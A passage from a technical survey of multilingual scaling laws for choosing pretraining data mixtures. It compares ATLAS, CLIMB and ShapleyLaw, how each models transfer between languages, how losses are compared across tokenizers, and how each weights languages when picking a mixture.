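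The law also does not distinguish new text from repeated text. This made little difference in runs of 50 billion tokens, where even a model trained only on Indic languages would go through the 41 billion available tokens about 1.2 times. But for normalised losses, the recommended Indic share stays at 29.8% however long the run is. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, that is 298 billion tokens, or about seven passes over the Indic text. The model would make about 12 passes over the Marathi text, which has only 2 billion tokens, and the predicted loss would be the same as if all of that text were new.

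## Scaling laws that include transfer between languages

Under the family law, the Chinese loss is the same whether the rest of the mixture is Japanese or Spanish. Three later laws correct this. ATLAS (Longpre and colleagues, ICLR 2026) converts text in other languages into an equivalent amount of text in the target language, the one whose loss the law predicts. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLIMB, in which the conversion rate depends on the target language's own share and on the length of the training run. ShapleyLaw (Cao and colleagues) keeps the form of the family law but replaces the family's share with a weighted sum of all the shares. In the formulas below, j is the target language and i is any other language in the mixture.

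### ATLAS and effective data

ATLAS is the Chinchilla law with effective data in place of D:

L_j = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(D_j; U_j) + τ_1 · S(D_1; U_1) + τ_2 · S(D_2; U_2) + τ_3 · S(D_3; U_3) + τ_o · S(D_o; U_o)

S is the saturation function, which discounts repeated text. The first term of D_eff is the target language's own text. The next three terms are the text of three other languages, each with its own transfer weight τ. This weight is the number of target-language tokens that one token of the other language replaces. The last term combines all the remaining languages under a single weight. With one λ for all the saturation functions, the law has ten constants for each target language.

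The three languages can be those expected to help the target most or those that appear with it most often in the training mixtures. Longpre and colleagues got better results with the second choice. That makes sense, because a fit can only estimate a language's weight if the number of tokens in that language varies between runs. The weights start from the scores in the transfer matrix and then change during fitting.

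For example, suppose a model trains on 100 billion tokens, with Catalan as the target language. The corpus has 4 billion distinct Catalan tokens and the model trains on 8 billion, so it makes two passes over the Catalan text. No other text repeats. The corpus size, the weights and λ = 0.5 are invented.

| Text | Training tokens | After the discount for repetition | Invented weight | Effective Catalan tokens |
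|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 billion | 7.15 billion | 1 | 7.15 billion |
| Spanish | 20 billion | 20 billion | 0.20 | 4.0 billion |
| French | 12 billion | 12 billion | 0.10 | 1.2 billion |
| English | 40 billion | 40 billion | 0.05 | 2.0 billion |
| All others | 20 billion | 20 billion | 0.01 | 0.2 billion |
| Total | 100 billion | | | 14.55 billion |

Half of the effective data for Catalan comes from other languages. With β = 0.3, this extra data makes the data term of the Catalan loss 19% smaller than it would be with the Catalan text alone.

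By the same arithmetic, moving 5 billion tokens from English to Spanish adds 0.75 billion effective tokens. Moving them from English to Catalan adds about 2.0 billion, even though all of them are repeats. But each pass over the Catalan corpus adds less than the one before, and after about 4.2 epochs another Catalan token is worth only 0.2 of a fresh one, the same as a Spanish token. After that, adding Spanish lowers the Catalan loss more than adding Catalan does.

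The weights are constant, so a Spanish token replaces 0.2 Catalan tokens no matter how much Catalan text the model has already been trained on. This is probably too simple, because a single weight cannot be positive in one case and negative in another. English lowered the Arabic loss when Jeha and colleagues had little Arabic text, but raised it when von Rad and colleagues had plenty.

### How well ATLAS predicts losses

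Longpre and colleagues report 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In 134 runs, they continued training an existing multilingual model on one language. The other 640 runs started from scratch: 260 on one language, 240 on two languages, 20 on the UniMax mixture of 420 languages, and 120 on equal shares of 4 to 50 languages.

They fitted each law several times, each time withholding a different part of the data, and measured how much of the variation in the withheld losses the law explained (R²). An R² below 0 means the law does worse than predicting the average loss every time. The table gives averages over eight languages.

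| Law | Random 20% of points | Largest models | Longest runs | Most computing power | Unseen mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, target tokens only | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Family law | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target tokens only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with all other languages as one term | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
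| ATLAS, with three separate languages as well | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

A single term for all the other languages is enough to predict results for larger models and longer runs, but it barely helps with unseen mixtures, which the family law still predicts better. Giving three languages separate weights raises R² on unseen mixtures from 0.66 to 0.82 but adds almost nothing in the first four tests. A developer therefore needs the separate weights only when choosing a mixture.

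For models trained on a single language, ATLAS predicted better than the other two scaling laws only for the largest models (0.88, against 0.78 for the law of Muennighoff and colleagues and 0.68 for Chinchilla).

The laws were fitted to runs with one language, two languages or the UniMax mixture, then tested on unseen mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. A developer is more likely to need predictions for unequal shares, such as the effect of raising Hindi from 2% to 6% while English stays at 40%, and the test included no mixtures of that kind.

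The weights for some languages are also based on very little evidence. Swahili is one of the eight languages in the average, but it is in none of the bilingual runs. Apart from the equal-share mixtures, the only multilingual runs with Swahili are the UniMax ones, in which the shares never change. Those runs can't show whether English or French helps Swahili more, so its separate weights must depend heavily on their starting values, and the transfer matrix's values for Swahili are estimates rather than measurements.

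The fitted values of E are no more believable than those of the family law. In separate Chinchilla-type fits to the UniMax runs, E was zero for five of six languages. The law may still predict well at 8 billion parameters, since Longpre and colleagues tested it there, but these values are a reason to distrust it at much larger sizes.

### CLIMB and the effective share

Suppose that a model trains on 100 billion tokens, 10% of them Arabic, and ends with the Arabic loss that an Arabic-only model would reach after 18 billion tokens. In CLIMB, the effective share of Arabic is then 18%, and transfer has added 8 percentage points to the actual share. To find the equivalent number of tokens, Guo and colleagues first train models on Arabic alone and fit L_j = E_j + B_j/D^β_j. They then solve that formula for the number of tokens that gives the observed loss. Written p̃_j, the effective share is

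p̃_j = (1/D) · (B_j/(L_j − E_j))^(1/β_j)

They computed it for more than 300 runs of models with 1.2 billion parameters. The runs used two, three or five languages and 5 to 100 billion tokens. Four regularities stood out.

1. Transfer matters most when the target's own share is small. As that share rises, the effective share climbs more and more slowly, until it follows a straight line.
2. Which other languages are in the mixture matters mainly when the target's share is small.
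3. Adding more languages moves the straight part of the curve up or down and changes where it begins, but does not change its slope.
4. Transfer gets weaker as the total number of training tokens grows.

The formula for the effective share reproduces these patterns:

p̃_j = p_j + (sum over i ≠ j of t_ij · p_i) · (1 − exp(−η_j · p_j))

t_ij = b_ij + k_ij/D

The strength of transfer from i to j is t_ij, which can be negative. It approaches b_ij as the run gets longer, which fits von Rad and colleagues' finding that transfer declines during training and then levels off. Multiplying the effective share by D gives the number of effective tokens. The b part adds effective tokens in proportion to the length of the run, while the k part adds a fixed number, so it matters less in longer runs.

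Putting the effective share into the single-language formula gives the full law:

L_j = E_j + B_j/(D · p̃_j)^β_j

The next table shows the shape of the curve for invented constants, with t_ij = 0.2 for every other language and η_j = 20.

| Actual share | Added by transfer | Effective share | Effective share divided by actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 points | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 3.6 points | 4.6% | 4.6 |
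| 10% | 15.6 points | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 10.0 points | 60.0% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |

Transfer shrinks relative to the actual share with each row of the table. In percentage points, it first grows and then shrinks, because a language with a large share leaves only a small share for the others. When a language's share is zero, its effective share is also zero and the predicted loss is infinite. The family law has the same fault. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only languages in the training data.

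Their explanation of η_j also seems to be reversed. They say a language with a large η_j depends on transfer over a wider range of shares. But in the formula, a larger η_j brings the last factor close to 1 at a smaller share, so the curved part of the line ends sooner.

### The cost and accuracy of CLIMB

To fit the law, Guo and colleagues train three models per language at each of two token budgets, or 6 · K runs for K languages. One of the three is trained on that language alone. In the other two, the language gets a randomly chosen share of the data and the other languages divide the rest equally. Sixteen languages take 96 runs, which at about ten hours each on 64 H100 processors is about 61,000 processor-hours.

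For sixteen languages, the law has 544 constants to estimate from those runs, four for each language (E, B, β and η) and two for each ordered pair of languages. The procedure probably cannot separate them all. In the runs for Arabic, the other languages always have equal shares, so the Arabic losses from those runs can be used to estimate only the average strength of transfer into Arabic. To distinguish the effect of Spanish from that of Korean, a developer would also need the Arabic losses from the Spanish and Korean runs. The published algorithm records only one loss per run, for the language whose share the run set, but a developer could use all the losses without training more models.

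Guo and colleagues fitted three laws at 100 billion tokens and used them to predict results at 1 trillion tokens. The next table gives each law's R² at both scales.

| Law | Tokens | 2 languages | 3 languages | 5 languages | 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 100 billion | 0.649 | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.768 |
| No transfer | 1 trillion | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.767 |
| Family law | 100 billion | 0.832 | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.836 |
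| Family law | 1 trillion | 0.830 | 0.852 | 0.822 | 0.834 |
| CLIMB | 100 billion | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| CLIMB | 1 trillion | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.936 |

The rows for 1 trillion tokens are the most informative test, and CLIMB has a large lead there. A law with 544 constants should fit the data used to estimate them, but overfitting alone would not explain its lead after a tenfold increase in training. In bilingual runs, the formula also matched the loss closely for language shares from 1% to 99%. It was less accurate below 25 billion tokens, where transfer was unstable.

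Oddly, the R² of the two simpler laws fell by at most 0.002 between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Extrapolating that far usually lowers R² more, even for a good law, and these two already left a sixth to a third of the variation unexplained.

All of these fits used models with 1.2 billion parameters, and the law does not include N. To apply the law to a larger model, a developer has to either assume that the constants stay the same or repeat all 6 · K runs at the new size. That assumption contradicts the finding by Longpre and colleagues that transfer improves with model size.

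CLIMB doesn't account for the lower value of repeated text either. The sixteen languages all have large corpora, but this omission would still matter in a long training run. Cao and colleagues count 52 billion tokens of Korean in FineWeb2, so a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, 10% of them Korean, would go through that text almost twice.

### Languages as players in a game

Cao and colleagues measure transfer with the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are languages, and the gain is the reduction in the target language's loss when a model trains on a given group of them. Each language contributes the same amount of text, so larger groups also have more training data.

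Suppose the target language is Chinese and the possible training languages are Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In this invented example, training on Chinese alone lowers the Chinese loss by 6.0 compared with an untrained model, Japanese alone by 4.2 and Spanish alone by 3.0. Training on Chinese and Japanese lowers it by 6.6, Chinese and Spanish by 6.3, Japanese and Spanish by 4.8, and all three by 6.9.

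How much Japanese lowers the loss depends on which languages are already in the training data. It lowers the loss by 4.2 if it is added first but by only 0.6 if it is added after Chinese. A language's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the languages could be added.

| Order of joining | Chinese adds | Japanese adds | Spanish adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Spanish | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
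| Chinese, Spanish, Japanese | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Japanese, Chinese, Spanish | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Japanese, Spanish, Chinese | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Spanish, Chinese, Japanese | 3.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Spanish, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.65 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The three values add up to 6.9, the whole reduction. For K languages, let v_j(S) be the reduction in the loss of language j after training on the group S, and |S| the number of languages in the group. The Shapley value of language i is then

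φ_ij = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! · (K − |S| − 1)!/K!] · [v_j(S and i) − v_j(S)]

The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the languages in S come before i. The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties one might want of a fair division: the values add up to the whole gain, languages that always contribute equally get equal values, a language that never contributes gets zero, and the values for two separate tasks add up to the value for both together.

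These properties are good for dividing a reward, but they may not be the right ones for choosing a mixture. In the example, 70% of Japanese's value comes from the two orders in which it joins first, when the model has no other text. A developer who cares about Chinese will always include Chinese, so Japanese adds only 0.6 rather than 2.0, with or without Spanish.

### The law built on Shapley values

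To put different target languages on the same scale, Cao and colleagues convert the values into transfer strengths between 0 and 1:

s_ij = exp(φ_ij − the largest value for target j)

In the example, the strengths are 1 for Chinese, 0.19 for Japanese and 0.09 for Spanish. The aggregate transfer to language j is the sum of all the shares, each multiplied by its strength, and it takes the place of the share in the family law:

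Θ_j = s_1j · p_1 + s_2j · p_2 + … + s_Kj · p_K

L_j = (E_j + A_j/N^α_j + B_j/D^β_j) · Θ_j^(−γ_j)

The law can therefore describe the experiment that contradicted the family law, in which half the text was Chinese and almost all the rest was either Spanish or Japanese. With the invented strengths, Θ is about 0.55 with Spanish and 0.60 with Japanese. If γ is 0.1, the predicted Chinese loss is 0.9% lower with Japanese than with Spanish. In the related experiment, where Chinese was held at 5%, ShapleyLaw explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese loss.

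Strengths cannot be negative, so the law cannot represent a language that harms another. Cao and colleagues never saw a negative Shapley value, but one is unlikely in their game because a language that joins a group adds its text without displacing any. They also tried a conversion that lets a strength fall to zero, but it gave larger errors in all seven languages they tested.

Like the family law, ShapleyLaw multiplies E by the factor for the mixture. ATLAS and CLIMB avoid this by putting the mixture inside the data term, which approaches zero as the run gets longer.

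### Estimating the values from one run

Computing exact Shapley values for K languages requires training a model on every possible group of them, or 2^K − 1 models (7 for three languages, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten). Cao and colleagues instead use a single run of a 50-million-parameter model trained on equal shares of all the languages.

The method uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters a loss fastest. At each training step, it computes one gradient from the Japanese text in the batch and another from held-out Chinese text. If they point the same way, the Japanese part of the step also lowers the Chinese loss. The dot product of the two gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, estimates the size of that drop. The sum of these estimates over all steps is the estimated value of Japanese for Chinese.

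The estimate treats the languages' contributions to a step as separate amounts that add up, so the order of joining no longer matters and the averaging has no effect. It therefore measures only how much Japanese helps in a run that already contains every language. That is arguably closer to what a developer wants to know, but it differs from the value that the game defines.

For seven languages, the estimated values had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones. In five of them, the law fitted about equally well with either set of values. The average relative error rose from 0.015 to 0.036 in French and from 0.009 to 0.023 in Korean, but remained small in both.

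### From 50 million parameters to 3.2 billion

The method saves compute only if values from a small model also hold for a large one. Cao and colleagues computed the strengths for six languages with models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, both trained on 50 billion tokens. The correlation between the two sets was 0.999. Much of that correlation comes from each language's strength for itself, which is always the largest, but it was still 0.989 without those values.

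The ranking of helpful languages therefore hardly changes when model size increases fivefold. The correlation is less informative about the amount of transfer, because it would stay the same if every transfer strength between different languages rose by half. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models transfer more, at sizes well above 243 million parameters.

Predictions for larger models are better evidence. Cao and colleagues used strengths from the small model to fit the law to models with up to 1.46 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of four models with 3.2 billion parameters. Each of the four was trained on 100 billion tokens, with language proportions taken from Common Crawl, FineWeb2 and two existing language models. The average relative error ranged from 0.004 for English to 0.018 for Korean.

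The law was also accurate on mixtures not used to fit it. At up to 1.46 billion parameters, it explained at least 99% of the variation in the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese losses. On randomly chosen mixtures at 243 million parameters, it explained 94% to 99%. In a test with the smallest models, the researchers removed every mixture containing English from the fit and predicted the loss for a mixture of English and German with an error of 0.009. Results for German, French and Spanish were similar.

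The random mixtures leave out very small shares, which matter most for small languages. Cao and colleagues excluded any mixture in which a language had 1.5 billion training tokens or fewer, because training became unstable, and they also removed some outliers. In a run of 100 billion tokens, that rules out every share up to 1.5%, and most languages in a model for a hundred languages would have a smaller share than that.

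ShapleyLaw counts repeated text as if it were new. When choosing a mixture, Cao and colleagues cap each language's share at the amount of usable text. Some of the runs used to fit the law probably did repeat text. One mixture had equal parts of Finnish, Croatian and Malay, which gives Malay 33 billion training tokens from a corpus of 12 billion.

### Choosing among the three laws

| | ATLAS | CLIMB | ShapleyLaw |
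|---|---|---|---|
| Constants per target language | 10 | 2K + 2 | 6, plus K − 1 transfer strengths |
| Runs needed | No stated minimum; 640 runs from scratch in the study | 6K | One small run for the strengths, plus runs at several sizes and mixtures |
| Repeated text | Discounted | Counted as new | Counted as new, with a cap on shares |
| Model size in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transfer depends on length of run | No | Yes | No |
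| Largest model in the tests of predicted loss | 8 billion parameters | 1.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Longest run | 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 100 billion |

ShapleyLaw's single run supplies only the transfer strengths, so a developer still has to estimate the other six constants from models of different sizes trained on different mixtures. It probably still needs the least compute of the three when there are many languages, because those runs can serve every target language.

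ATLAS is the only one of the three that suits a mixture with many small corpora, because the others either ignore the lower value of repeated text or don't allow repetition. CLIMB has the most convincing account of how transfer changes with the amount of text, and the best evidence for long training runs, but only for one model size. The formulas could be combined into a law with CLIMB's transfer term, ATLAS's discount for repeated text and a term for model size, but it would have even more constants to fit.

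The published R² values cannot show which law predicts best, because the three teams used different languages, mixtures and held-out data. None of them compared all three laws on the same losses.

### ATLAS on sparse models

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, refitted several laws to new data. Most of their models are mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks, called experts. These models use only one expert per layer for each token. They trained 64 models with 1 to 32 experts on 1 to 200 languages, then withheld from the fit either the largest models, those with 32 experts or those trained on 200 languages. A final test used a much larger model, with 1.15 billion active parameters out of 21 billion stored. The table gives the typical error in the predicted loss (root mean squared error).

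| Law | Largest models withheld | 32 experts withheld | 200 languages withheld | Much larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, target tokens | 0.071 | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.234 |
| ATLAS, active parameters | 0.071 | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.233 |
| ATLAS, stored parameters | 0.073 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.256 |
| Law of Dag and colleagues | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.173 |

Compared with the new law, ATLAS did worst on models with 32 experts, where its error was more than four times as large. ATLAS uses one number for model size, and a model with 32 experts has about as many active parameters as a model with one, so ATLAS predicts nearly the same loss for both. Counting all the stored parameters reduced the error a little. Longpre and colleagues designed ATLAS for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so these errors show a limit on where it applies and do not contradict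 their results.

ATLAS did no better than Chinchilla, which is more surprising. This may be partly because Dag and colleagues list their version of ATLAS among the laws that don't discount repeated text, although the original does. They also used only four language mixtures, each containing the previous one, which leaves little variation for estimating transfer weights. On the much larger model, whose training repeated the text of many languages more than four times, ATLAS still narrowly had the lowest error of the older laws.

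The refit also shows that R² can make a law look better than it is. With 32 experts withheld, ATLAS had an R² of 0.956, because much of the variation in these losses is between languages, and a law with separate constants for each language captures that easily. When Dag and colleagues withheld the models with 200 languages, an adapted version of the family law had an error of 1.54, against 0.10 for ATLAS.

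## Choosing the objective and solving for the mixture

The best mixture under a fitted scaling law depends on the unit of loss and on the weight each language gets in the objective, often more than on the choice of law.

### Comparing losses across languages

In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on a single language family had a loss of 0.635 per token for Indic and 2.829 for Germanic. The researchers attribute such gaps to the tokenizer, whose vocabulary covers some languages much better than others, so the figures don't mean that Hindi is four times easier to predict than English. If the tokenizer splits a Hindi word into many fragments, most of them are easy to guess from the ones before, which lowers the average loss per token.

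A common remedy is to count bits per byte:

bits per byte = (total loss on a text) / (ln 2 · number of bytes in the text)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the natural logarithm to bits. A loss of 2.8 per token with 4 bytes per token is about 1.01 bits per byte. Bits per byte still depends somewhat on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that it equals tokens per byte times the model's loss in bits per token, and both vary between tokenizers. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, which is 3.9 bits per byte if a token averages 4 bytes and 5.2 if it averages 3.

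The problem is more serious between languages, because the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained separate models for six languages with the same computing budget. They also trained on English padded with dummy bytes, which double its length without changing its content. The last column of the table is the product of their first two figures, in bits per byte of equivalent English text.

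| Language | Bytes for the same content (English = 1) | Bits per byte | Bits per English-equivalent byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| French | 1.2 | 0.795 | 0.95 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 0.602 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.461 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.337 | 0.88 |
| Padded English | 2.0 | 0.492 | 0.98 |

Padding alone halves the figure for English. Measured in bits per byte, English looks almost three times as hard as Hindi, but after correcting for length, the six languages are within about 14% of one another. The remaining differences are weak evidence of which language the models handle best, because the test texts were web pages with different content.

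*Apples to Apples?* (2026) uses translated text to avoid that problem. It compares 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The ranking of languages by bits per byte correlated strongly with their ranking by length in bytes (−0.94), as did per-token loss with the number of tokens (−0.93). The total loss on a translated sentence had no significant correlation with its length in bytes, characters or tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also prefers bits per translated sentence for comparing languages. However, translated sentences may not resemble the text a model will process in use.

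Unigram-adjusted loss takes a different approach. It subtracts the loss of a very simple model that knows how frequent each token is but ignores the context:

adjusted loss = average of [−ln p(token given its context) + ln q(token)]

Here q is the token's frequency in the language. If a token makes up a thousandth of the text and the model gives it a probability of 5%, the model's loss is 3.0, the simple model's loss is 6.9 and the adjusted loss is −3.9. The adjusted loss measures how much the model gains from context, so easy fragments no longer make a language look well learned just because they are common.

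With a fixed tokenizer, q doesn't depend on the mixture, so the adjustment subtracts a constant from each language's loss and doesn't change which mixture minimizes the weighted sum. Bits per byte and loss per sentence multiply each language's loss by a constant, which can change the best mixture because it has the same effect as changing the language's importance weight. For example, if an Indic sentence took four times as many tokens as its translations into the other languages, measuring loss per sentence instead of per token would raise the best Indic share under the family law from about 13% to 33%.

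### Importance weights

The next table shows how much the weights matter. It compares four objectives under the same family law, with the constants for 397 million parameters. "Normalised" means each loss is divided by the loss of a model of the same size trained on that family alone.

| Family | Sum of per-token losses | Sum of normalised losses | Normalised, Indic counted twice | Lowest worst normalised loss |
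|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 22.8% | 16.4% | 13.2% | 14.7% |
| Slavic | 16.9% | 19.5% | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| Indic | 12.6% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 31.0% |
| Germanic | 24.5% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 22.7% | 18.5% | 24.4% |

With equal weights on per-token loss, the families with the largest losses dominate the sum, and Indic gets the smallest share. He and colleagues consider it fairer to use the normalised sum, which divides each family's loss by its single-family loss. Another advantage is that the unit cancels out, because converting tokens to bytes or sentences multiplies both losses by the same constant. The normalised sum still relies on the judgement that a 1% increase in loss matters equally in every language.

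A developer can also weight languages by their number of speakers or expected users. Cao and colleagues suggest user demand or the priorities of a benchmark. Shares follow such weights closely, as in the column that counts Indic twice. Ten times the weight gives a language roughly eight times the share under the family law with an exponent γ of 0.1, and about six times under a law in which only the data term responds to the share, with β = 0.3. Weights proportional to speakers would therefore leave a language with a thousandth of Hindi's speakers almost none of the mixture, so a developer who wants to serve small languages needs a minimum weight or a minimum share.

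The mixture in the last column prioritises the worst-performing language by minimising the largest of the five normalised losses. The minimum occurs when all five are equal, here at 1.166. This objective needs a sensible baseline. Minimising the largest per-token loss instead would give about 96% of the tokens to Germanic, whose loss is the highest under almost any mixture, and practically nothing to Indic. The 96% figure is extrapolated far beyond the shares used to fit the law, but the problem doesn't depend on its exact value.

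The average loss over the training text is a poor objective, although training code logs it by default. It weights each language's loss by that language's share of the text, so a developer could lower it by training only on the language with the lowest loss per token.

### The two steps of CLIMB

Once the weights are set, solving the family law takes a few lines of algebra. ShapleyLaw needs a numerical solver, but its weighted loss is convex, so the solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. CLIMB has no such guarantee because transfer depends on the target language's own share, so Guo and colleagues, who proposed the law, split the problem in two.

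The first step ignores how transfer arises and asks how to divide a fixed total of effective shares. An extra point of effective share should lower the weighted loss by the same amount in every language, which gives the target proportions

d_i ∝ (w_i · B_i · β_i)^(1/(1 + β_i)) · D^(−β_i/(1 + β_i))

The second step looks for actual shares that maximise the total effective share while keeping its division close to d. The developer picks a constant ρ that sets the penalty for departing from d. The published formula mistakenly adds up effective shares that have already been scaled to sum to 1, so the term to be maximised is constant. The unscaled shares were presumably intended.

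Guo and colleagues argue that the two steps together are equivalent to minimising the loss directly. That would be true if the total effective share were the same for every division, but transfer makes it vary. Take two languages with equal constants and β = 0.3, and suppose that each token of A replaces 0.2 tokens of B while B does nothing for A. Equal effective shares require 56% A. Minimising the loss directly gives 61%, because tokens of A count toward both languages. The error has little effect in this example, as the sum of the two data terms is only 0.14% higher at 56% than at 61%.

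Cao and colleagues offer an approximate formula for ShapleyLaw that gets the effect of transfer between languages backwards. It gives smaller shares to languages that help many others. Their own condition for the optimum implies that these languages should get larger shares, because a token that lowers several losses is worth more than one that lowers a single loss. Languages that receive a lot of help need less text of their own.

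Guo and colleagues tested CLIMB by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in sixteen languages. The table shows their results averaged over fourteen benchmarks.

| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| CLIMB | 45.3 |
| Equal shares | 44.0 |
| Separate law for each language, no transfer | 43.4 |
| Natural distribution | 43.1 |
| Family law | 43.1 |

CLIMB scored highest on every benchmark except a Chinese knowledge test, where equal shares scored 34.8 and CLIMB 33.7. Its largest gain over equal shares was 4.1 points on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Almost a third of that gain came from English, one of the test's six languages, where accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.6%. CLIMB also trailed on the Chinese part of XWinograd, where the natural distribution scored 3.5 points higher.

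The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the mixture, again using 1 trillion tokens, and reported that it outperformed the other mixtures by an average of 3.4%. This is evidence that a mixture chosen at one model size still works at a larger one, even though CLIMB has no term for model size.

### The ten-language comparison

Cao and colleagues compared more methods on a smaller scale, with 243 million parameters and 100 billion tokens. They trained a model on each mixture and added up its per-token losses in ten languages. The table shows six of their nine mixtures.

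| Language | Equal shares | ShapleyLaw | Temperature sampling, a = 0.5 | Family law | ATLAS | FineWeb-2 (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0% | 26.0% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 80.6% |
| German | 10.0% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| French | 10.0% | 1.5% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Spanish | 10.0% | 1.5% | 13.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Chinese | 10.0% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 12.1% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
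| Japanese | 10.0% | 13.4% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 28.0% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 10.0% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 10.2% | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| Finnish | 10.0% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| Croatian | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| Malay | 10.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| **Sum of losses** | **24.440** | **24.108** | **24.683** | **24.749** | **25.353** | **27.133** |

ShapleyLaw had the lowest total, and equal shares, with a tenth of the tokens for each language, came second, 1.4% higher. The top two were in the same order for normalised losses, at 11.813 and 11.985. Every other method did worse than equal shares, which require no experiments. The natural distribution was far behind, but the total counts Malay as much as English, so it heavily penalises a mixture with 0.1% Malay. A developer with mostly English-speaking users would rate the same model much higher.

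In the ShapleyLaw mixture, French, Spanish and Malay each get 1.5%. No calculated mixture in the comparison gives any language less, so 1.5% was apparently the minimum allowed. In this run, that share is 1.5 billion tokens. When Cao and colleagues fitted the law, they discarded random mixtures with a language at or below that level, so the recommended shares for three of the ten languages are at the edge of the range covered by the data. The total also doesn't show how much those three languages lost.

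In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own method won. He and colleagues found that the family law beat equal shares, but both later teams found that it did worse than equal shares. Guo and colleagues measured it below equal shares on thirteen of fourteen benchmarks. Those later results are the closest to independent tests, and they count against the family law, although each team had a competing method. Other researchers do not appear to have run a comparable test of CLIMB's or ShapleyLaw's mixtures. The only test of ATLAS as a source of mixtures came from a rival, who had to estimate its many constants from other data.

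Equal shares are the most consistent competitor. They came second on both of Cao and colleagues' objectives, on average in Guo and colleagues' tests, and in three of He and colleagues' four tests. All these experiments used five to sixteen languages or families with at least several billion tokens each. With a hundred languages, equal shares would require repeating the smallest corpora many times.

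### Optimising accuracy instead of loss

Developers usually care about what a model can do, and loss is a convenient substitute. Cao and colleagues tested this substitute by comparing loss with accuracy on three benchmarks. Within one language, accuracy followed exp(−loss) closely in most cases, with an average R² of 0.933, though only 0.675 for Japanese on XWinograd. But the same drop in loss raises accuracy by different amounts in different languages, which changes the best mixture.

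They demonstrated this with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description. When the objective was to maximise average accuracy over English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian, ShapleyLaw's mixture was 95.7% English, 4.0% Croatian and 0.1% each of the other three. The resulting model averaged 35.6%, compared with 35.5% for the FineWeb-2 proportions, which are 90.3% English, and 34.3% for equal shares.

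Random guessing gets 25% on this test, so all of these models were weak. At that level, extra English text probably raised the English score while extra French text hardly moved the French one, so adding English would have been the easier way to raise the average. The best mixture might well be different for a larger model. The 0.1-point gap between the two English-heavy mixtures is also too small to show which is better. The experiment does show that the same law can give a mixture with 26% English for one reasonable objective and 96% for another, although the two mixtures covered different sets of languages.

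Loss may also understate how much mixing helps a language with little text. In Jeha and colleagues' larger models, adding English helped as much as adding a certain amount of Arabic text, and that amount was larger when measured by accuracy than by loss.

### Methods without a multilingual law

Other methods choose a mixture without a formula for transfer. Researchers developed most of them for domains, meaning kinds of text such as web pages, books and code, but in principle they can also apply to languages.

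RegMix, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses many tiny models as stand-ins, or proxies, for the large one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes its main experiment, on 17 domains:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures.
2. Train a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the result to be optimised, such as a held-out loss, from the shares.
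4. Search a large number of candidate mixtures for the one with the best prediction.
5. Train the large model on that mixture.

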